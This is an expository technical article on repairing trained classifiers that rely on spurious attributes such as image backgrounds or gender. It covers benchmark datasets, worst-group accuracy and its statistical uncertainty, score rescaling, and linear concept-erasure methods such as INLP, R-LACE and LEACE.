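# Post-hoc debiasing of trained classifiers by erasing a spurious attribute

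## What a debiasing layer is and what problem it addresses

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, and modern classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples. Post-hoc debiasing is a family of methods for repairing a classifier after training. They address its reliance on a property of the input that happened to accompany the right answer in the training data but should not decide it, such as the scenery behind an animal or the gender of a face. The methods leave the trained network unchanged and add a small layer, often just one matrix and one vector, that acts on the numbers inside the network or on its outputs. Much of the research uses a few benchmark data sets, and the most common starting point is a set of bird photographs.

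### The Waterbirds case

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto water or forest scenes from another. The classifier has to tell waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) from landbirds (all other species). In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against forest, which splits the 4,795 images as follows.

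| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The four counts appear in *ExMap* (2024) and many other papers, but *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) assigns them to the groups differently, with waterbirds on water as the largest. Only the arrangement above matches the original paper's count of 56 images for waterbirds on land.

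The *label*, y, is the correct answer for an input, here waterbird or landbird. The *spurious attribute*, z, is a property of the input that is correlated with the label in the training data but should not determine the classifier's answer, here the background. A *group* consists of all examples with the same combination of label and attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. *Average accuracy* is the share of all test examples that the classifier gets right, so it depends on how many examples are in each group. The Waterbirds test set, unlike the training set, splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so Sagawa and colleagues weight the four group accuracies by each group's share of the training set. All average accuracies for Waterbirds below use this weighting.

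Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average error over all training images. A rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly, or 95%. The other 240 images have little effect on the average, and the 56 waterbirds on land make up only about 1% of the training set. The training objective includes no specific penalty for getting an entire group wrong.

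A network keeps using the background even after it can recognise birds. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains why using a simplified linear model in which each cue agrees with the label with a fixed probability and the cues are independent given the label. With unlimited data, logistic regression lets a cue that is right with probability p contribute its log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), for or against a class. A background that is right 95% of the time contributes log 19, about 2.9. If the bird's shape were readable 90% of the time, it would contribute log 9, about 2.2, and the background would determine the prediction whenever the two disagreed. At 98%, the shape would contribute about 3.9 and determine the prediction instead, though the background would still pull the score towards the wrong answer. A deep network is not this model, but the same pressure applies because using any cue that carries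 extra information about the label lowers the average error.

Large networks can also fit exceptions by memorising them. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) traces the poor results of very large models on minority groups to training that tends to favour solutions that require memorising few examples. A network that uses the background has only the exceptions left to memorise. The 2019 measurements fit this account. After a single pass through the training data, a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group in the test set, close to what the background rule alone would give. After 300 passes, it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and its test accuracy was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% on the worst group.

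### What the network has learned all the same

An image classifier of this kind has two parts. A long stack of layers turns the image into a vector of numbers, the *features*, also called an embedding or representation. The *final layer*, or head, is a single linear map from the features to one score per class. From here on, x stands for the features, not the image. With weights W and offsets b, the class scores are Wx + b.

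Errors caused by the background could arise in either part of the network. The stack may never compute anything useful about the bird, in which case no small added layer can help. Or the features may describe both bird and background, and the final layer may give the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by showing trained networks the test birds on plain grey. A network trained on a version of Waterbirds with the usual 95% correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained on balanced data, where background and bird were unrelated, reached 94.7% on the grey images. Even when background and label always matched in training, accuracy was 94% on grey images, compared with 38.4% on ordinary ones.

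On Waterbirds, the features hold nearly everything the classifier needs, which is the main reason to expect a small repair to work. But a debiasing layer cannot restore information the network never computed. These networks had already learned from ImageNet, a large general photograph collection, before they were trained on Waterbirds. The researchers also used artificial images that paired an easy handwritten digit with a harder photograph of a car or truck. The digit always matched the label, and the researchers could not recover the harder cue nearly as well as on Waterbirds.

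### Three other data sets

CelebA, from *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014), contains about 200,000 photographs of more than 10,000 celebrities. A professional labelling company supplied the attribute labels, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). The usual task is to tell blond hair from dark, with gender as the spurious attribute. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 (about 1%) show blond men. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023) reports that 44% show dark-haired women, 41% dark-haired men and 14% blond women.

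For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations. The classifier predicts a person's occupation from their biography, with the opening sentence that names the occupation removed. The spurious attribute is gender, which the researchers took from the pronouns. Deleting first names and gendered words narrowed the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their occupation, but the gap in each occupation still correlated with its share of women, at 0.71 to 0.74 instead of 0.82 to 0.86.

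Every image in UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the background and a second object. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, pasted cars onto city or country scenery and placed an object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, beside each one. The task is to tell city cars (sedans, hatchbacks) from country cars (trucks, vans). The background and the object each match the car type 95% of the time, independently of one another. Car type, background and object together define eight groups. In two of these groups, neither the background nor the object matches the car, and each contains 10 of the 4,000 images of its car type (0.25%).

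The second shortcut makes the problem much harder. The supplement to the UrbanCars paper, *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), reports that ordinary training reaches 97.6% accuracy over the training mix. Accuracy falls by 15.3 points where only the background is unusual, 11.2 where only the object is, and 69.2 where both are. Alavi's linear model behaves similarly because log-odds add up. To outweigh two misleading cues of 2.9 each, the car itself would have to be readable more than 361 times out of 362. Suppressing one shortcut can also increase reliance on the other, which is the difficulty the UrbanCars paper's title refers to.

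### Changing the training

The best-known remedy, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), changes the training itself, and later work on these data sets compares against it. Sagawa and colleagues introduced Waterbirds together with a version of Group DRO suited to large networks. It minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest, rather than the average loss. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it while that group's loss is high, and scales each training step by the weight of the example's group. On its own, this left worst-group accuracy on CelebA unchanged at 41.1%, because a network that fits every training image has hardly any loss left in any group. It worked well with strong regularisation, which keeps the network from fitting the training set perfectly. In their tuned comparison, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds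 and from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5% and from 94.9% to 92.9%. Group DRO needs a group label for every training image. *Just Train Twice* (2021) avoids this by training once in the ordinary way and then again with extra weight on the examples the first network got wrong, so that only the tuning requires group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 86.7%.

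### Why correct a finished model

All of these methods need the training data, control over the weights and at least one full training run, usually several, because the settings need tuning. An organisation already using a model may have none of these. Zhang, Lu and Sang (2024), in *Inference-Time Rule Eraser*, cite the computation, CO2 emissions and industrial testing that retraining involves. They add that many models run as services that return only an answer, so a customer who finds a bias cannot access the weights to retrain the model.

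Retraining is also a problem when users with different tasks share a network's features, because retraining it for one user changes the results of all the others. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) note in *BiasFlow* that another task may benefit from the attribute that the first needs removed. For example, a hair-colour classifier should not rely on gender, but a different product might have a legitimate use for it. A debiasing layer that belongs to one task leaves the *frozen network*, meaning the trained network with its weights unchanged, available to everyone else.

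There are three usual places to attach the correction, and the choice depends mostly on what one can reach.

| Where the correction sits | Access it needs | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Between the features and the final layer | The features, and a way to pass altered features on | z for a sample of examples; some methods also use y |
| In the final layer | The features, and the right to edit or replace the final layer | y, and usually z, for a sample |
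| On the outputs | The class scores only | y and z for a small sample; some methods also need z for every new input |

A layer in the first position is an *eraser* if its purpose is to remove information about the attribute. A linear eraser can merge with the final layer into a single matrix, so the first two rows overlap for one fixed task, but they differ when other tasks also use the cleaned features. Training a new final layer on balanced data belongs to the second row. Some methods in the last row need z for every new input, which is a serious requirement. Zhang and colleagues point out that the older output corrections set a separate decision threshold for each demographic group, so the user has to know a person's group before the classifier can give its answer. Their own method doesn't require this information.

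All three positions come late in the network, and Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, question whether that is too late. They ran a classifier on an image and on a copy without some visual cue, then replaced the internal values at the cue's location with those from the copy, one layer at a time. The swap undid most of the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers but little of it from some depth onward, because the cue's influence had spread to other locations. They conclude that a correction at a fixed late layer may change the output without removing the accumulated dependence on the cue, and they propose a module that acts earlier, at a depth chosen for each image. This objection is weaker against erasers than it first appears, because the experiment tests whether a cue can still be removed at the location where it entered, while an eraser works on the whole feature vector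 regardless of location. The proposed module also needs a mask that outlines the cue in every image, which is possible for scenery but hard to imagine for gender in a biography.

### What the layer should achieve

Zhang and colleagues want the layer to remove the rule that relies on the attribute and preserve the rule the model was built for. Either is trivial alone. A layer that does nothing preserves both rules, while one that maps every image to the same vector removes all dependence on the background but also all information about the bird.

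"Less dependence on the attribute" needs a more precise definition, because some association between predictions and the attribute is correct. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of images with water backgrounds show waterbirds, compared with under 2% of images with land backgrounds. A perfect classifier would therefore predict "waterbird" far more often over water, and forcing the two rates to be equal would cause mistakes. Debiasing should remove only the dependence that remains among examples with the same label, so that the prediction for a waterbird does not change with the background. How closely an eraser keeps to removing only this dependence matters a great deal when the label and attribute are strongly correlated.

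Even a debiasing layer that erases the right attribute can lower a classifier's average accuracy. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for regression models, a trade-off between reliance on a spurious cue and test error, in which some reliance can help on new data that resemble the training data. A debiased Waterbirds classifier stops using a cue that is right 95% of the time, so its average accuracy over the training mix of groups may fall while its worst-group accuracy rises. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the mix of groups the classifier will meet in use and on how bad it is to fail one of them.

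Hiding an attribute for privacy is a separate goal from debiasing, although it uses many of the same tools. Privacy is judged by how accurately anyone with access to the features can infer a person's gender, whereas debiasing is judged by the classifier's predictions. The features can still reveal gender even if the final layer gives no weight to the part that carries it, which keeps gender out of the predictions. Deng and colleagues found something similar in a network trained on CelebA with Group DRO. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.3%, yet a simple classifier could predict gender from its features with 92.5% accuracy. A new final layer trained on the same features with the original unbalanced data had a worst-group accuracy of 40.7%, close to the 40.0% of a network with ordinary training. The remaining gender information may be harmless to someone who needs only the original classifier's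 predictions, but anyone who passes the features on to others has a reason to erase it.

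## Measuring average and worst-group accuracy before and after

Whether a debiasing layer is worth the loss in average accuracy depends on the mix of groups the classifier will be used on. A small constructed example illustrates this numerically.

### An example with two cues

Suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and that a classifier can use two cues, the background and the bird's shape. The background matches the label in 95% of cases, and the shape predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in every group. A classifier that uses only the background has an average accuracy of 95% but a worst-group accuracy of 0%, because it misclassifies every bird whose background doesn't match its label. A classifier that uses only the shape scores 85% on both measures.

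Ordinary training would settle on the background, the more reliable of the two cues.

A classifier can also follow the background on a random fifth of cases and the shape on the rest. Its average accuracy is then 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 85 = 87%, and its worst-group accuracy is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 85 = 68%. Each point of average accuracy gained by using the background lowers worst-group accuracy by 8.5 points. The average still rises because the groups that lose accuracy contain only 5% of the cases.

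Now take the same classifiers to a place where background and bird are unrelated, so that the background is right only half the time.

| Cases decided by the background | Average where background and label agree 95% of the time | Average where they are unrelated | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| A random fifth | 87% | 78% | 68% |
| None | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Erasing the background lowers average accuracy by ten points in the first population and raises it by 35 in the second. Average accuracy would stay the same in a population where the background agrees with the label 85% of the time, exactly as often as the shape does. The trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy therefore depends on the population used to compute the average, as well as on the classifier.

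Seo and Han (2025), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, report both the usual average accuracy and the plain mean of the group accuracies, which is the average for a population with equally large groups. On CelebA, Group DRO had a lower usual average than ordinary training (93.2% against 95.5%) but a much higher group mean (92.0% against 77.7%). On Waterbirds, its usual average was also lower (95.8% against 97.2%) and its group mean higher (92.5% against 89.4%). Weighting each group's accuracy by its expected share gives the average for any other mix of groups.

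### Many operating points from one model

A single trained classifier can also give many pairs of average and worst-group accuracy, depending on how its class scores are turned into answers. Normally, the class with the highest score is the answer. Seo and Han first multiply each class's score by a fixed factor. With two classes and scores that are probabilities, this just moves the threshold. If the score for "blond" is multiplied by s and the score for "dark" is left unchanged, the classifier answers "blond" whenever the probability of "blond" exceeds 1/(1+s), so a factor of 4 lowers the threshold from 50% to 20%. Each value of s gives one average accuracy and one worst-group accuracy, and trying many values traces a curve without any further training. Seo and Han choose the factor that does best on a validation set (labelled examples kept out of training and used to choose settings) and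 then apply it to the test set.

They also tested two finer versions. One sorts the validation examples into 20 clusters by their features and gives each cluster its own factors. The other, attribute-specific scaling, finds separate factors for each value of z. Since z is unknown for a new image, a small extra classifier has to estimate it. On CelebA, attribute labels for about 160 training images (0.1%) were enough to train an estimator that was right 92.6% of the time, and worst-group accuracy reached 88.4%. Because this version uses the attribute by design, it suits someone who wants more equal accuracy but not someone who wants to stop the classifier from using gender at all.

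In their main results for class-specific scaling, Seo and Han chose the factors separately for each measure, so the best worst-group and average accuracies belong to two different classifiers. On CelebA, for a network with ordinary training, one choice of factors raises worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 82.8%, and another raises average accuracy from 95.5% to 95.8%. The table below pairs accuracies that come from the same factors (three runs each; the worst-group figure for CelebA is slightly lower here, at 82.1%).

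| Model and scaling | CelebA worst group | CelebA average | Waterbirds worst group | Waterbirds average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, unscaled | 34.5% | 95.5% | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| Scaled for average accuracy | 45.0% | 95.8% | 79.1% | 97.5% |
| Scaled for worst-group accuracy | 82.1% | 92.2% | 81.6% | 97.2% |
| Scaled by cluster for worst-group accuracy | 87.2% | 91.5% | 89.3% | 94.1% |
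| Group DRO, unscaled | 88.4% | 93.2% | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| Group DRO, scaled for worst-group accuracy | 89.7% | 93.7% | 89.1% | 96.4% |

The large gain on CelebA comes with a drop of about three points in average accuracy. That is still a very good result for changing one number. It also beats Just Train Twice, which scored 75.1% in the worst group and 89.8% on average in the same experiments. Group DRO does better on both measures on CelebA, while on Waterbirds scaling by cluster has slightly higher worst-group accuracy but a lower average. The claim that a rescaled ordinary model can match recent debiasing methods is best supported for methods that train without group labels.

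The difference between the two data sets probably comes from which classes the difficult groups belong to. On CelebA, the worst group, blond men, belongs to the rarer class, so a lower threshold for "blond" helps it directly. On Waterbirds, the two groups with unusual backgrounds belong to opposite classes. Pushing the scores towards "waterbird" helps waterbirds on land but hurts landbirds on water, so one factor for the whole data set can help much less.

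To compare whole curves, Seo and Han propose *robust coverage*. For each minimum average accuracy c from 0 to 100%, they find the best worst-group accuracy that any scaling achieves while keeping the average at or above c. Robust coverage is the mean of these values over all c, which is the area under the best part of the curve. On CelebA it is 83.0% for ordinary training, 77.3% for Just Train Twice and 87.3% for Group DRO. Just Train Twice more than doubled worst-group accuracy before scaling, but its curve is worse than that of ordinary training. Giving more weight to the rare class during training led to a coverage of 82.9%, almost the same as ordinary training, because it mostly moves the model along the existing curve.

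Robust coverage has a drawback as a test of erasers, because it gives a higher score to a model that has more options, including the option of relying on the attribute. In the two-cue example, the shape alone has a coverage of 0.85 × 0.85, or 72.3%. A classifier that can also mix in the background adds a triangle of area ½ × 0.10 × 0.85, which brings the coverage to 76.5%. Erasing the background therefore lowers the coverage, although no other choice gives better worst-group accuracy. The average accuracy used in the measure also depends on the test set's mix of groups.

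Comparing the curves at the same average accuracy avoids this problem. If an eraser gives 85% in the worst group and 92% on average, the relevant comparison is the original model's worst-group accuracy when it is rescaled to the same 92% average. On CelebA, rescaling alone might give most of the improvement. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, make a similar case with tabular data, mostly from the US census. They trained 11,000 models, using several methods for equalising error rates between racial groups. The single most accurate model, with a separate threshold set for each group, matched or beat everything else they tried.

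Cruz and Hardt trace many earlier claims of progress to two faulty comparisons. Some researchers compared methods built on different underlying models, so gains from a better model could be mistaken for gains from a better correction. Others compared a method that equalised error rates only roughly with thresholds that equalised them exactly, which lowers accuracy more. Post-hoc debiasing largely avoids the first problem, because the corrected and uncorrected classifiers share a frozen network, but the second problem, comparing at different operating points, still applies in full. Cruz and Hardt's result makes simple rescaling the natural baseline, but it doesn't show that erasers are unnecessary, because they did not test images or text and their thresholds need z for every new input.

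### How uncertain a worst-group figure is

Worst-group accuracy is noisy because it depends on the smallest groups. The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images, and *ExMap* lists 467 and 466 in the two landbird groups and 133 in each waterbird group. If a classifier gets a share p of n examples right, the standard error of that share is √(p(1−p)/n), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. At 90% accuracy on 133 images, the interval extends 5.1 points to each side, so the true accuracy could easily be 86% or 94%. Narrowing the interval to one point on each side would take about 3,500 images from that group.

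The smallest validation group has as many as 133 images because Sagawa and colleagues made the pictures themselves and could balance the backgrounds in the validation and test sets. They warn that tuning on a skewed validation set would be noisier. A set of the same size with the training mix would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, and the interval at 90% accuracy would be 16 points either way. Crossing several attributes makes the groups smaller still. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) gives the example of a diabetes data set in which almost half of the groups had fewer than 25 people.

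The usual formula also fails in very small groups, where it understates the uncertainty. If the classifier gets all 14 images in a group right, p(1−p) is zero, so the interval has zero width. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes this effect in tests for group differences, which then report differences that don't exist, and uses a Bayesian test for small samples instead. For a single accuracy, the Wilson interval is a simple replacement. For 14 right out of 14, it runs from about 78% to 100%.

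Taking the minimum over groups adds a downward bias. Suppose that a classifier's true accuracy is 90% in both waterbird groups. Chance will put one measured accuracy below the other, and with 133 images in each group, the lower one is 88.5% on average. More groups or smaller groups would lower it further. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examine six summaries of the gap between groups, such as the difference between the best and the worst, and find that chance inflates all six on average. For the variance of accuracy across groups, they show that the expected measured variance is the true variance plus the average squared standard error of the groups.

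Resampling the data (the bootstrap) is a common way to get an interval for a complicated statistic, but it doesn't remove this bias. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true accuracy and about 50 people each. The ordinary 95% bootstrap interval for the variance across groups contained the true value, zero, in none of 1,000 repetitions, because resampling adds noise to the noise already in the data. Subtracting both brought coverage to at least 99%. The problem is much milder with four groups than with 100, but an interval around each group's accuracy is still safer than one around the minimum. A simple correction that makes all four intervals hold jointly with 95% confidence widens the one for 133 images from 5.1 to 6.5 points. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) develops bootstrap bounds for auditing many groups at once, and rescales them because the direct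 version is too loose to be useful in small groups.

A before-and-after comparison can be more precise than either figure alone, because both classifiers are tested on the same examples. Suppose the original classifier gets 111 of 133 images right and the corrected version gets 120, a gain of 6.8 points. Treating these results as two independent samples gives an interval of about 8 points either way, which includes zero. If the correction fixed 12 errors and introduced 3 new ones, the classifiers differ in accuracy only because of those 15 images. Taking this pairing into account narrows the interval to 5.6 points either way, which excludes zero. This calculation requires the individual predictions from before the correction, so they are worth keeping along with the totals.

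### Tuning on the worst group

Most debiasing methods have settings to choose, such as how strongly to regularise or how much to remove. Choosing them by worst-group accuracy requires attribute labels for the validation set, even for methods such as Just Train Twice that don't use these labels in training. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Spread Spurious Attribute* that the results of such methods are very sensitive to this tuning.

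Using those labels for both fitting and tuning leaves few for each. Kirichenko and colleagues train a new final layer on half of the validation data and use the other half to choose among seven strengths of regularisation. On Waterbirds that leaves about 66 images in each of the smaller groups, so an accuracy of 90% has an interval of 7 points either way. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) reports that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 89.8% when tuning used the full labelled validation set to 86.2% when it used 5% of the set, or about 60 images. Seo and Han saw a similar pattern on CelebA. With 1% of the validation set, roughly 200 images of which perhaps two show blond men, scaling with one set of factors still reached 79.2%, but the standard deviation between runs rose from 3.3 to 10.3 points. Scaling by cluster, which has many more factors to fit,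 dropped from 88.7% to 60.4%.

Small samples are harder to avoid outside the benchmarks. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared correction methods on limited image data. They kept the strong correlation in the validation set, as a hospital with few unusual cases would have to. With so few minority examples, they could not reliably choose a model or its settings.

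The final figures have to come from a test set not used for tuning. If someone tries 20 settings that are all truly 90% accurate in the smallest group, the best of them will look better than 90% on the validation set by luck. With 133 images in that group and errors independent across settings, the best score would average about 95%. In practice the errors overlap because every setting is evaluated on the same images, so the excess is smaller, but the best score is still biased upward.

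When group labels are missing, some researchers use worst-class accuracy instead, as *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) does for its comparisons. Whether this works again depends on the mix of groups. A classifier that uses only the background gets 95% of each class right on data with the Waterbirds training mix, so worst-class accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. On the balanced validation set, the same classifier gets only half of each class right, which makes the problem obvious. Success on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that worst-class accuracy will work on a validation set drawn from skewed data.

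It also matters that the groups are fixed in advance. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) note in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* that any imperfect classifier has a worst-group accuracy of zero under some grouping, since one group could contain only its errors. Worst-group accuracy is therefore informative only for groups that someone had a reason to care about before seeing the errors.

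### Readable and used

Group accuracies show how well the classifier performs on each group, but not why it performs badly on one of them. An attribute that can be read from the features may not affect the predictions. If the final layer is linear, the attribute's average effect on the score can be calculated exactly. Let δ be the average difference in features between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and let w be the difference between the final layer's weights for "waterbird" and "landbird". If δ is large compared with the ordinary variation between images, the background is easy to read from the features. However, the background shifts the score by w·δ on average, which is zero if w and δ are orthogonal.

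We can test whether the attribute z is readable from the features by training a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict it and measuring the probe's accuracy on new examples. Raw accuracy can mislead, because in the Waterbirds training mix, always answering "land" is right 74% of the time, and a probe that recognised only the type of bird would be right 95% of the time. Running the probe separately on waterbirds and landbirds, with equal numbers of each background, removes both effects. Accuracy well above 50% then means that the features contain information about the background beyond what the label implies. A linear probe detects only information that a linear model can use, so stricter audits train more powerful classifiers.

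To test whether a classifier's predictions depend on the attribute, one can change only the attribute and count how many predictions change. On Waterbirds, this means pasting the same bird onto both kinds of background. In the two-cue example, the classifier that follows the background in a fifth of cases would change 20% of its predictions, and the one that follows only the shape would change none, even if its features clearly encoded the background.

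Such clean swaps are rarely available outside artificial data. Swapping pronouns in a biography is easy, but it can miss subtler cues. De-Arteaga and colleagues still found gaps between men and women after deleting the explicitly gendered words. Swapping gender in a photograph of a face requires a generative model, which may change more than gender. Delzer and Bender survey other tools. Attribution methods mark the parts of an image that contributed most to an answer. They suit scenery better than gender, because gender has no region of its own in a face. Concept activation vectors measure how strongly the output changes when the features move along a direction that represents a chosen concept. When none of these is practical, the accuracy gap between groups with the same label is a rough guide, though it can mislead because the photographs in one group may be harder to classify.

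### An acceptance checklist

- Run the uncorrected model on the same test examples, both as it is and with rescaled class scores. The corrected model should do better in the worst group than the rescaled original at the same average accuracy.
- Report the accuracy and the number of examples for every group. A correction can rescue one group by damaging another, and the minimum alone may hide this.
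- Give an interval for each group, using a method that works in small samples, and a paired interval for the change from before to after.
- Set a floor for average accuracy before tuning, and name the mix of groups it refers to. Then choose the setting with the best worst-group accuracy among those that stay above the floor on the validation set, and confirm the result on the test set.
- Measure again after release, with newly labelled examples, because the contents of a group can change while its name stays the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds, and the worst-group accuracy of one method that had done very well on the original test set dropped by about 34.7%.

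## Fitting a linear eraser to the features

A linear eraser replaces each feature vector x with r(x) = μ + P(x − μ) before the final layer, where μ is the average feature vector and P is a fixed square matrix. Fitting the eraser means choosing P, which the newer methods calculate directly from a few averages. Fitting takes five steps.

1. Run the frozen network on a sample of examples whose attribute z is known, and store the features that reach the final layer.
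2. Calculate three things from the sample: the mean μ, the covariance matrix Σ of the features, and the vector g, which holds the covariance of each feature with the attribute.
3. Calculate P from Σ and g.
4. Insert the eraser before the final layer. The class scores become W r(x) + b, which equals a single linear layer with weights WP and offsets b + W(μ − Pμ). The corrected classifier therefore costs no more to run than the original. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, use the same merging trick inside generative models.
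5. Check the result on examples that played no part in the fit, using a new probe for the attribute and the accuracy in every group.

Only fitting and checking the eraser require attribute labels. Once P is fixed, every new input goes through the same matrix, so classifying a biography doesn't require knowing the person's gender. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) also describes an "oracle" version that changes the features even less but needs each input's z at prediction time.

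### What P has to do

*Linear guardedness* means that no linear model can predict the attribute from the features with a lower average loss than a constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss, including squared error and the logistic loss common in probes. Belrose and colleagues prove that it holds exactly when the features and the attribute have zero covariance.

The proof is short for an attribute with values 0 and 1. Let π be the share of examples with z = 1, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean features for z = 1 and z = 0. Then

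g = E[xz] − E[x]E[z] = πμ₁ − π(πμ₁ + (1−π)μ₀) = π(1−π)(μ₁ − μ₀).

The covariance is zero exactly when the two means are equal.

Suppose the features x have the same mean μ for both values of z, and take any linear predictor of z with score w·x + b. Its average score is w·μ + b for each value of z. Because the loss is convex in the score, the average loss over all examples with one value of z is at least the loss at that average score (Jensen's inequality). Always guessing w·μ + b therefore does at least as well as the predictor.

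Now suppose that g is not zero. Under squared error, the best constant guess is π. Adding εg·(x − μ) to this guess changes the average error by −2ε‖g‖² + ε²Var(g·x), which is negative when ε is positive and small enough. A linear predictor therefore has lower error than the best constant guess, which completes the proof.

Even when a guarantee about losses holds, a linear rule can still predict z accurately. For example, suppose a single feature equals −1 for 90% of the examples with z = 0 and +9 for the rest, with the signs reversed for z = 1. Both means are zero, so logistic regression can't use the feature to lower its loss. Yet the rule "positive means z = 1" is right 90% of the time. Such cases require strong outliers, but a probe's loss alone would not reveal them.

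The eraser P changes the features' covariance with the attribute from g to Pg, so it achieves linear guardedness exactly when Pg = 0. An attribute with several values has one covariance vector for each value, and P must send all of them to zero. Many matrices meet this condition, including the zero matrix, which erases everything. The methods below differ in how they choose P and in how much else they remove.

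### From many directions to one

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar et al., 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) three years before the equivalence proof. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, then removes each feature vector's component along the classifier's weight vector, so that classifier can no longer predict the attribute. A new linear classifier trained on the resulting features can usually still beat chance, so INLP repeats the process until no new one can. For a two-valued attribute, each round removes one dimension.

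The researchers first tested INLP on GloVe, a set of vectors that represent English words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words had dropped from 100% to 49.3%. They then applied INLP to *Bias in Bios*, using 300 classifiers on features from the language model BERT. After they retrained the final layer, accuracy at predicting occupations was 75.2%, down from 80.9%. The *recognition gap* is the root mean square, over the 28 occupations, of the difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognises each occupation. It fell from 0.184 to 0.095.

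INLP needs so many rounds because a classifier's weights do not usually point along g. Linear regression, for instance, gives weights proportional to Σ⁻¹g, which put more weight on features with little variance. If two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 1, and g is proportional to (1, 1), the regression weights are proportional to (0.25, 1). Removing that direction turns (1, 1) into about (0.71, −0.18), so some covariance with the attribute remains. A second round removes it, but also removes the only dimension left. Removing the direction (1, 1) instead would have eliminated the covariance in one round and kept one dimension.

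Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) prove in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* that INLP can remove more directions than necessary in linear regression. Their method, R-LACE, treats erasure as a game between two players. One chooses a linear predictor of the attribute to minimize the loss, and the other chooses a fixed number of directions to remove to maximize it. The removal therefore has to work against the best linear predictor trained afterwards, whereas each INLP round only disables the classifier it has just trained. The game has no closed-form solution for classification, so R-LACE widens the set of allowed projections to a convex set and alternates gradient steps between the two players.

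They compared the methods on the biographies, using features from a BERT model that had not been fine-tuned on occupations, and retrained the final layer after each erasure. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

| Method | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy | Recognition gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
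| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |

Removing one well-chosen direction hides gender from a linear classifier about as well as removing 100 INLP directions, and it lowers occupation accuracy by 0.3 points instead of 7.2. The number of directions doesn't explain the whole difference, because removing 100 directions with R-LACE lowers accuracy by only 1.9 points. INLP's directions seem to carry more information about occupation. When BERT is first fine-tuned on occupations, 100 rounds of INLP lower accuracy only from 85.1% to 85.0%.

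R-LACE still requires a gradient search. For linear regression, however, the same paper gives an exact solution to the game, which is to remove the direction g. For a two-valued attribute, g points along the difference between the two groups' means, so calculating it doesn't require training a classifier.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) uses *mean projection*, which subtracts from each vector its component along μ₁ − μ₀. On GloVe, a single projection had the same effect as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP. On the biographies with BERT features, occupation accuracy was similar, at 75.2% for mean projection and 74.7% for INLP.

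INLP raised the agreement between GloVe's word similarities and human ratings from 0.373 to 0.489, while mean projection left it at 0.373. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by adding random projections after their mean projection, so the gain came from deleting dimensions in general, not from removing gender.

They also warn that a few outliers can pull a mean away from most of the data, leaving the attribute easy to predict after the projection. This is consistent with the guarantee above because they judge success by accuracy, and their difficult cases resemble the example with values of −1 and +9. Replacing the means with a multidimensional median solves the problem in theory but takes too much computation in high dimensions.

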